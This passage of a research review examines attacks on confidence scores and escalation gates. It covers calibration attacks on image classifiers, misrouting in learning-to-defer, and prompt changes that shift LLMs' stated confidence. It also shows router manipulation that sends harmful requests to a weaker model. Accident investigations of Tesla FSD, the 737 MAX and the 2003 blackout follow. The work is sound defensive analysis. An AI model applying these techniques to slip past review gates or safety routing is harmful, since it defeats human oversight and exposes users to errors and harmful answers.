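Ensembles offered partial protection. The researchers altered images to lower the ViT's confidence, then tested them on an average of the ViT and the ResNet. The ensemble's ECE rose from 2.8% to 9.1%, far less than the ViT's rise to 57.2%. But its average confidence fell from 92% to 71%, enough to make a confidence gate escalate many more cases. The paper does not discuss the ensemble's accuracy, but it must have fallen to about 80% or less, because average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE. If the published figures are right, the attack changed some of the ensemble's labels even though it left the ViT's unchanged, and an accuracy dashboard would have shown the drop.

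Most of the defences they tested against the maximum attack helped less. For the ResNet, the results were:

| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE after attack, CIFAR-100 | ECE after attack, Caltech-101 | ECE after attack, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 60.6% | 39.7% | 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 64.3% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Training on ordinary attacks | 79.0% | 43.1% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
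| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 50.4% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Misleading the attacker's search | 88.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 9.7% |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference. Training on attacked images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. One of the paper's own proposals, training on calibration attacks, protected the ResNet less than training on ordinary attacks did. Three models from a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers had an ECE of 14% to 19% before the attack and only 21% to 25% after it, but they were right only 62% to 69% of the time. Emde and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet, where training against attacks raised calibration error on unaltered images from 3.7% to 9.0% but limited it to 13.5% under the most harmful of their four attacks at the smaller of two sizes.

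One defence misleads the attacker's search by slightly altering the scores the model returns. It was designed for attackers who rely on those scores, so there is no reason to be confident that it would work against an attacker who uses a copy of the model.

Compression scaling, the paper's other proposal, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. It is based on the assumption that an accurate model should have high scores, and it moves all scores into a narrow range near the top, usually the highest three or four of fifteen bins, so that none is below about 0.73. This corrects the average score but raises the scores of wrong answers along with those of right ones, so a gate that kept its threshold of 0.95 might pass more frauds than before. Obadinma and colleagues suggest instead reviewing a fixed share of cases, those with the lowest scores.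 That would also stop an attacker from flooding the reviewers, but it works only if wrong answers still tend to score lowest, and the maximum attack tries to reverse that order. They expect much of the order to survive because raising confidence is slow, but they measured only calibration, so their results do not show whether it did.

The certified bounds on confidence discussed earlier do not cover changes this large. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.05 moves the image a distance of about 19, while the largest certified radius in those results was 1.

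### Sending cases to the wrong expert

An attacker can also interfere with the choice of who decides, without changing the answers or their confidence scores. In learning to defer, a trained *router* sends each case to the model or to one of several experts, whichever seems likely to do best. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies two attacks on the router. An *untargeted* attack sends the case to anyone but the best choice. A *targeted* attack sends it to a particular expert, for example a specialist who is paid per case and shares the money with the attacker.

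In the first experiment, the model was right on 61.0% of CIFAR-100 images and three simulated experts were right on 53.9%, 45.1% and 5.8%. The weakest expert could recognise only five of the 100 classes, and the attacker knew this. In the second experiment, the task was to predict Californian house prices from tabular data, with experts trained on different regions. In the third, it was to detect objects in photographs, with one expert trained on animals and one on vehicles. The table compares ordinary routers with routers trained with SARD, the paper's defence.

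| | Image accuracy: ordinary | SARD | House-price error: ordinary | SARD | Detection score: ordinary | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 9.7 | 39.0 |
| Most harmful attack targeting an expert | 13.4% | 62.1% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 17.4 | 39.5 |

When the attacker targeted the weakest expert, the ordinary router's accuracy fell to 13.4%, which suggests that roughly nine in ten images went to that expert. Letting the model decide every image would have given 61.0%, so the ordinary router was much worse than no router. Even the defended router reached only 49.8% under the untargeted attack. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experiment assumes that the altered image misleads only the router and that the model and the experts answer as if the image were unaltered.

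SARD trains the router on the usual cost of a wrong assignment plus a penalty for how much its preferences shift when someone alters the input within a set limit. Its theorem is a *consistency* guarantee that, under certain conditions on the available routers, bringing the training loss close to its minimum also brings the worst-case cost of misrouting close to the lowest achievable. Unlike a certificate, the theorem does not guarantee that any particular case will go to the right expert. Both training and testing used numerical search to find the worst alterations, so a better search might find ones that do more harm than the table shows.

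The experts were all simulated. A radiologist who receives a case outside her specialty may notice and pass it on, which a simulated expert cannot do. But a hospital has far fewer experts to spare than a simulation, and an attacker who sends every case to one of them can overload her even if all her answers are right.

### Forcing a model to do all its work

Some image models have a built-in escalation rule. A network with *early exits* has small classifiers attached at several points along its layers. If the first classifier is confident enough, the network returns its answer and stops. Otherwise, the network continues to the next exit and, in difficult cases, to the last layer. The threshold works as it does in the payment gate, except that a doubtful case gets more computation instead of going to a reviewer.

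An attacker who keeps confidence low at every early exit makes the network run to the end. Suppose 80% of images normally leave after a quarter of the computation and the rest use all of it. The average is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 of a full run. If the attack works on every image, the average rises to 1, so the same hardware can handle only 40% as many images. The answers may be as accurate as before, or more accurate, since the last layer is usually the most accurate. Operators could therefore detect the attack from processing times but not from a drop in accuracy.

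The harm is limited because no image can take more than one full run of the network. An operator with enough hardware for that load loses only the savings from early exits. For a battery-powered camera or a vehicle that must brake within a fixed time, however, those savings may be what made the model usable. An attacker who raises confidence instead makes the network accept an early answer that its later layers would have corrected.

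### What a real attacker can see and change

Obadinma and colleagues' main attacks rely on seeing a numerical score after every query. Someone making a card payment sees only whether it goes through, and each failed attempt may get the card blocked. Hiding scores and limiting attempts therefore make an attack harder, but neither measure rules it out. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack needs only the predicted labels, because the attacker works out the changes on substitute models. Attacks transferred this way tend to be weaker than direct ones. When Obadinma and colleagues tested the ResNet on images altered to lower the ViT's confidence, the ResNet's ECE rose from 5.1% to 10.4%, or to 19.6% if the attacker had full access to the ViT. Attacking the ResNet directly raised its ECE to 54.0%.

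A thief also can't alter other people's payments. He can raise the scores of his own payments, but to overload the reviewers he would have to submit many doubtful payments himself.

Small changes to pixels are realistic when the attacker supplies the image file, as with a photograph for an insurance claim, but much less so when the system's own camera takes the picture. The traffic-sign experiments altered digital images, but a pattern stuck on a real sign would have to work at different distances and in different light, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on vehicles in traffic.

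The house-price experiment shows that routers for tabular data can be vulnerable too, but its attacker had unusual freedom to change the inputs. The researchers trained their defence against changes of up to 25% of the variance of the features, and the experts' regions depended on latitude, which an attacker cannot change by filling in a form differently. In a payment, the buyer chooses the amount and the delivery address, but the bank's own records supply the age of the account. However, a thief can make large changes to the fields he controls.

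Fraud models may also be more vulnerable because fraud is usually very rare. Obadinma and colleagues found that both of their models became more vulnerable when some classes were much rarer than others in the training data. Image experiments can't show how much this matters for payments, but a bank could find out by letting testers change only the fields a buyer controls, by any amount, and measuring the error rate among the payments the gate then passes.

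## Experiments with language models that report confidence or decide when to escalate

A language model receives its instructions, the user's question and any supporting documents as one stream of text. Anyone who writes part of that text may be able to change the answer, the confidence score and the decision to escalate.

### Where the confidence score comes from

Operators have four main ways to obtain a confidence score from a language model. Suppose they ask one whether a payment is legitimate:

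| Source | Example | What the operator needs | How input text can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 as its next word | A model that exposes these probabilities | Misleading text can make a wrong answer the likeliest next word |
| Stated percentage | The model writes "yes, 90%" | Only the written answer | The text can also tell the model which percentage to write |
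| Agreement | Nine of ten repeated answers are "yes" | Several runs per question | All ten runs read the same misleading text |
| Separate scoring model | A second model reads the case and returns 0.90 | A second model and labelled examples to train it | The text can mislead the second model too |

Token probabilities (a token is a word or part of one) suit short answers best. A long answer can be worded in many ways, so a low probability may only mean that several wordings were good. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, point out that many leading models do not expose their internal figures, which is one reason why stated percentages have attracted so much research. Agreement between repeated runs can also be unreliable, because a single forged document can cause the same error in every run.

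### Stated percentages under attack

Obadinma and Zhu, who had earlier worked on the calibration attacks on image models, tested whether small changes to a question could lower the confidence percentage that a model states. They used 200 questions each from MedMCQA (medicine), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several reasoning steps). The models gave their percentages directly, after reasoning, after rating each step of the reasoning, or as an average over several answers. The researchers altered the questions by replacing words with synonyms, swapping or deleting words, or adding typing errors, while trying to keep the meaning.

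| Models and attack | Average fall in confidence | Questions with a fall | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, synonyms | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, random word changes | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, random word changes | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o, random word changes | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |

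Average confidence fell most, by about 30 points, when GPT-3.5 rated each step of its reasoning on StrategyQA. Averaging several answers gave no protection. On TruthfulQA, random word changes lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.8 points when it averaged several answers and by 4.1 points when it reasoned once.

When a confidence score decides which answers to accept, changed answers matter more than drops in confidence. Random word changes to the medical questions lowered GPT-3.5's directly stated confidence only from 93.7% to 92.3%, but changed 31.7% of its previously correct answers. Confidence fell on only 14.5% of the questions, so many of the new errors probably had scores at least as high as before.

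In other tests, too, stated confidence hardly changed when the input was damaged. Obadinma and Zhu deleted the most important words of a question one after another. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence changed by less than 15 points even with most of the question gone. Attacks designed only to cause errors lowered confidence by at most 5 points. Obadinma and Zhu describe this as robustness, but in a gate that relies on confidence, stable confidence is more dangerous than falling confidence, as it was with other damaged inputs.

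Phrases that simply asked the model to change how confident it was caused very large shifts in its stated confidence. Changes to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, did more harm than changes to the question. Random word changes in the system prompt lowered confidence by an average of 11.2 points. An attacker who can alter the system prompt affects every later user, including those who ask harmless questions.

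All of the attacks tried to lower the models' stated confidence. In a system that escalates answers below a confidence threshold, this would overwhelm reviewers with cases. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that raise confidence to have less effect because the models already state high percentages, but even a small rise can be enough to move an answer past the threshold.

Most of the defences failed, and some also changed the model's stated confidence on clean prompts. One defence rewords each prompt before the model reads it, and another randomly changes characters. Both are meant to disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen text, but they also change the confidence score because it depends on wording. With Llama-3-8B, rewording changed the confidence on 34% to 92% of clean prompts, depending on the questions and how the model was asked, and random character changes did so on 71.5% to 100%. Obadinma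 and Zhu also tried two filters, one of which looks for unnatural text. In most cases the filters let the majority of the attacks through, probably because this version of the attack used natural-sounding language.

Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. An operator who relies on stated percentages would have to repeat the tests.

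### Retrieved passages

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how this affects the confidence stated by four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged between 41% and 58% over four sets of questions, depending on the model and search method.

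To find out why, they gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, then added two unhelpful ones. Passages that supported a wrong answer damaged calibration most. The models made more mistakes, but their confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. Irrelevant passages, and passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, raised average confidence. Irrelevant passages also made confidence a noticeably worse guide to which answers were right.

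A second language model wrote the unhelpful passages, and nobody optimised them to deceive, so the experiment is better evidence about noisy search results than about attacks. Still, anyone who can add a page to the searchable collection can supply a passage that supports a wrong answer, and these findings suggest that the model's confidence would not reveal the conflict.

Liu and colleagues trained the models on about 2,000 examples to judge how useful each passage was before answering. This improved ECE by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. Under their rule, the model should ignore contradictory passages and rely on what it learned in training. That seems a poor rule for a gate, because operators often add a search to make up for the model's incomplete or outdated knowledge. Treating a contradiction as a reason to escalate would be safer.

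### Models that decide when to escalate

An operator can ask the model itself whether to act or escalate, instead of applying a threshold to a score. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on four tasks: predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. GPT-5-mini did only the first three. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

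The researchers wanted to separate a model's readiness to escalate from its opinion of its own accuracy. They therefore included a figure in each case, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure, fitted a straight line to the escalation rates, and calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
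|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite value |

The last column applies Chow's rule in reverse. A model that switches at 91% behaves as if an error were 11 times as bad as an escalation. For a value above 100%, the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. Size did not predict how readily a model escalated. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

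The prompts gave no costs, so none of these levels is wrong in itself. The danger comes when an operator replaces one model with another and keeps the same instructions. Suppose both models are right about 98% of one group of 500 payments and 75% of another 500, and that an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, as at the payment gate. If GPT-5-nano acted only at an accuracy of 91% or more, it would decide the first group and escalate the second, which would cost 1,000 for errors and 2,500 for reviews. If GPT-5-mini acted at 53% or more, it would decide every payment itself, and its errors would cost 13,500. Real models switch gradually from escalating to acting, so the actual difference would be smaller, but GPT-5-mini would still cost more. The operator might welcome the change at first, because the review queue would be empty.

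The models' estimates of their own accuracy also differed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each estimate from how often the model then escalated. Average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. These estimates are rough because several of the escalation curves they come from are irregular.

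An operator who replaces a model therefore has to measure, on the actual task, how readily the new model escalates and how well calibrated it is. If the model overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, it will be only 85% accurate when it follows an instruction to act at 95% confidence.

### Teaching a model to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then set the cost of an error at four escalations, which puts the right threshold at 75%, and counted how often the models made the correct choice:

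| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above one. The model then chose correctly in at least 98.3% of cases in every test, including the film choices, which were not part of its training. A two-line program could do the same calculation, so the result mainly confirms that the model learned to follow the rule.

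The rule also made the model depend on the figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the calculation. Overall, its share of correct choices fell from 100% to about 84%. When an error counted as much as four escalations, the share fell to between 48% and 68%, because nearly every invented figure was high enough to justify acting. This is the same mistake as filling an empty field in a payment record with a typical value. The researchers did not test a forged figure, but a model trained this way would presumably follow one, so changing 60% to 95% in a tool's report would turn an escalation into an action.

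A person reading the model's reasoning could have noticed the invented figure. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor, which is a case of degraded visibility. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested more recent models than Obadinma and Zhu did, but they did not test Astra or test any model under attack.

### Escalation in the middle of an answer

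A small model can also hand a task to a stronger one before finishing its own answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a method for this called Bayesian self-escalation. After each token, the system uses how uncertain the small model was about its next token to update *b*, the estimated probability that the finished answer will be right. This uncertainty is not itself a probability of error, so the developer has to learn how the two are related from earlier answers known to be right or wrong.

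The simplest rule compares two costs. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer, *γ* the cost of escalating, *q* the probability that the stronger model is right, and *k* the cost of finishing the answer locally. Escalating costs *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and continuing costs *k* + (1 − *b*)*L*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L* + *k*/*L*.

If the stronger model never makes mistakes and the answer is complete, this reduces to Chow's rule. With the payment gate's costs and a stronger model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold at the end of an answer is 0.85.

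This simple rule escalates too early because it doesn't account for information the next few tokens might provide. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that did account for it escalated 40% of cases instead of 68% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%.

Both rules depend on calibration. Shaikh proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, errors in *b* add at most *L* times their average size to the expected cost. At the payment gate's costs, an average error of 0.05 could add up to 5 per case, as much as a review. Confidently wrong answers do the most harm. When Shaikh's simulation gave 30% of the cases that would end in failure the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though more escalation was needed. Shaikh did not test an attacker, but an attacker would try to create such cases.

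The only test with real models used 257 short programming tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of them, and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system escalated 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average after 29% of the answer had been generated, and solved 74.7%. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model would have alone, but this comparison makes the method look more efficient than it is, because each token from the larger model takes more computation.

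The stronger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model had failed (55.7%), so a rule that assumed its overall accuracy of 80.9% would overestimate the value of escalating the hardest cases. The method also needs token probabilities while the model is still generating its answer, and many commercial services provide them only afterwards or not at all.

### Manipulated routing between models

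Many services reduce costs by sending easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a stronger, more expensive model. A separate model, the router, estimates the probability that the stronger model would give the better answer, and sends it the question if that probability reaches a threshold. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds text to the question to change the router's estimate.

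They used four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. On 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o alone scored 58 and Mixtral alone scored 14. Without an attack, each router sent half the questions to each model. The table gives the results for an attacker who could see the router's scores:

| Router | Normal score | Sent to strong model after upward attack | Score | Sent to weak model after downward attack | Score |
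|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 34.0 | 99.3% | 57.6 | 86.9% | 18.1 |
| Matrix factorization | 38.0 | 99.6% | 57.6 | 97.4% | 15.1 |
| Similarity to past questions | 38.0 | 94.8% | 56.0 | 85.4% | 21.5 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 33.0 | 92.9% | 54.9 | 50.9% | 33.8 |

The upward attack nearly doubled the use of the expensive model while improving the answers, so an operator who monitored only quality would have seen an improvement. An earlier study, *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), reports the same pattern. Its attacks were very successful at moving questions to the strong model, even when the attacker had prepared the text on a different router, and answers improved where the gap between the two models was large.

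Downward attacks were generally less successful, and this one failed almost completely on the Llama-based router. Zhang and colleagues think this is because added text tends to make a question look more complicated. Where the attack worked, it could also weaken safety. In a test of 250 harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer from the system using the matrix factorization router rose from 42.8% to 73.4%, because more requests reached the model that was less likely to refuse.

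A user who wants a harmful answer can alter their own request. An attacker who wants to waste a company's money or worsen other people's answers would normally have to intercept those people's questions, which is much harder. The two models are also old. Newer pairs may differ less in quality or refuse harmful requests equally often, which would reduce the harm from downward attacks but not the cost of upward ones.

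Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that screens questions before they reach the router. They report that it caught over 99% of existing attacks, with an average false alarm rate below 2.5%. An attacker who knows about the detector may evade it more often. Even at the reported rates, if one question in 1,000 were an attack, there could be about 25 false alarms for every attack caught.

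## Investigations of systems that did not detect failed sensors or alarms

Laboratory tests can show that confidence scores stay high when inputs are damaged, but they can't show what happens next in a car, cockpit or control room. The best evidence for that comes from accident and defect investigations. In each of the three cases below, a sensor or alarm stopped giving good information without any attack, the system kept operating without responding to the failure, and the people responsible for it found out late or not at all. Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2003 North American blackout have reached their findings, while the investigation of Tesla is still open.

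### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It relies only on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This is an escalation rule in which the driver is the reviewer, with only seconds to respond.

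The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

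A camera facing a low sun still produces an image, but if glare hides the car in front, the software may process that image much as it would an empty road, and nothing then triggers FSD to brake. The warning should have come while the driver could still act. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 29 metres a second, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs roughly 100 metres to stop. An alert that comes less than about 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle is therefore too late for the driver to avoid it.

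The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its Tesla FSD investigation to an *engineering analysis* covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated detection system, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. It has not found a defect. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), but it can also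 close the case after the analysis.

NHTSA next sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July 2026. The agency asked for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, the time from the first appearance of an obstruction to its detection and then to the alert, and the detector's counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause. Drivers dislike a car that brakes for a harmless patch of sunlight. Raising the detector's threshold is an easy way to stop this, but it also makes the detector miss more real hazards. It is not publicly known whether Tesla raised the threshold for this reason.

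Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A threshold determines when an alert appears, but a driver looking away from the screen may not notice it without the chime. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard or that the cameras were impaired.

In the letter, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates that it shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but the title is weak evidence of that. Electrek also quotes private messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon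 Musk, conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but argued that the radar then available added more noise than information. The experiments with corrupted sensors showed that this can happen. But even a radar too noisy to be a good guide to steering can still help to reveal that a camera can no longer see.

Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests, including those for crash data, alert thresholds and the radar document, from 12 August to 23 September. The public may learn little from the answers. Tesla has argued that publishing an earlier submission would cause it competitive harm, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that another response has no public version. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five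 years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis.

According to the same article, Tesla mainly checks the driver's attention with a cabin camera, and its owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore disable two safeguards at once, because it blinds the outward cameras and gives the driver a reason to wear sunglasses. None of the published findings on the nine crashes shows that this happened.

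### Crashes that leave no data

NHTSA's count of nine may be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) examined crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection fault that it said it had since fixed.

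Severe crashes are especially likely to go unrecorded. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators note that Tesla's own safety report lists poor mobile coverage and damage to a car's communications among the reasons Tesla may fail to capture an event. If the impact destroys the transmitter, Tesla's automatic system receives nothing. Citing the safety researcher Philip Koopman, the senators write that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. They were campaigning for stricter reporting rules, and their account of those crashes is second-hand, but a destroyed transmitter would prevent automatic reporting whether or not that account is accurate. Missing records lower the crash total and also make the remaining crashes look milder, because the hardest impacts are the most likely to destroy the transmitter. Other sources, such as police and news reports,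 can fill part of the gap.

The choice of time window can also leave crashes out of the FSD count. According to the letter, Tesla's published safety statistics count a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a hazard and the driver takes control eight seconds before the collision, Tesla's statistics do not count the crash as involving FSD.

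### One angle-of-attack sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two vanes, one on each side of the nose, that measure the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. It used only one of the two vanes on any flight. Each command could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilots had corrected the movement, MCAS acted again.

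Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reported in 2019 that the left angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS therefore acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The captain countered its nose-down commands more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

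The right vane was working, and an AOA DISAGREE message should have appeared once the two readings had differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. It never appeared because Boeing's display software enabled the message only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, and Lion Air had not. KNKT listed this among the contributing factors, since the message could have helped mechanics find the bad vane.

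The crew received other warnings, but none of these warnings identified the bad vane as the cause. The control column shook to signal a stall, and messages appeared about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both. On the previous day's flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Their written report mentioned the airspeed and altitude messages but not the shaking column or the switches they had used. Mechanics worked on the reported symptoms and returned the aircraft to service.

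Several people at Boeing knew about part of the problem. A 2020 US House of Representatives committee report on the aircraft said that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. Boeing discovered in 2017 that the disagreement message did not work on most of the fleet, but planned to fix it in a 2020 software update and did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

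Boeing had tested what pilots would do if MCAS acted wrongly, and had assumed that they would respond within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that these simulator tests moved the tail without simulating a failed vane. The pilots therefore saw one fault, without the shaking column and the stream of false messages that a real failure produces. Calibrating a confidence score on clean data and then using it on damaged inputs is a similar mistake.

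On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Shortly after take-off its left angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The crew knew the procedure used on the Lion Air flight the day before that airline's crash, which Boeing had since sent to airlines, and switched off the electric motor that tilts the tail. At high speed they could not move the tail by hand, and after they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the bad reading, while the NTSB thought that an object, probably a bird, had struck the vane. In either case, MCAS had no check that would have rejected the reading.

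In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a repair that makes the flight-control computers compare the two vanes. A difference of more than about 5.5 degrees with the flaps up disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Both crashes involved differences far above that limit. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes high, and its commands can no longer exceed what the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The disagreement message now works on every aircraft.

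Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes can show that one is wrong but not which one, as the bound on redundant sensors implies. The repaired system therefore switches MCAS off when they disagree, which is a sensible fallback because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The comparison also fails if both vanes go wrong in the same way, and a majority vote among three can fail if two do. In 2014, two of the three vanes on an Airbus A321 froze during a climb, and the flight computers accepted their readings and pushed the nose down until the crew intervened.

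### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The official inquiry, the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traced the start of the collapse to the area of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, where the control-room alarm program had stopped nearly two hours earlier. Its 2004 report supports this timeline:

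| Time | Event | What reached FirstEnergy's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nothing |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility asks about a line that briefly failed | A phone call, but no alarm to confirm it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over | An automatic page to computer staff |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too | Another page, and very slow screens |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and shuts off | No alarm |
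| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the main server | The server runs, but alarms do not |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and shuts off | No alarm, then calls from outside |
| 15:41 | A third line shuts off | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells computer staff that the system is not updating | |
| 16:06 | Another major line shuts off and the collapse spreads | |

The lines kept sending readings. An operator who opened the right screen could have found the missing line, but operators relied on alarms to alert them to changes, so nobody had a reason to look. They took an empty alarm list as a sign that the grid was stable. When people from other companies phoned to report trouble, the operators had evidence against those reports because their own system was apparently quiet.

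The first line was carrying less than half its rated load when it sagged into a tree. An overload warning would therefore not have helped, and the important alarm was the one reporting the line's failure. The inquiry concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before another line failed at 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators needed to know the state of their grid to make such a drastic decision.

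FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failures but did not tell the operators, who did not know there was a problem to ask about. The backup server did not restore the alarms because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state. After the restart, the staff confirmed that the server was running but did not check with the control room that alarms were appearing. The inquiry criticised FirstEnergy for having no procedure to keep operators informed of whether their monitoring tools were working.

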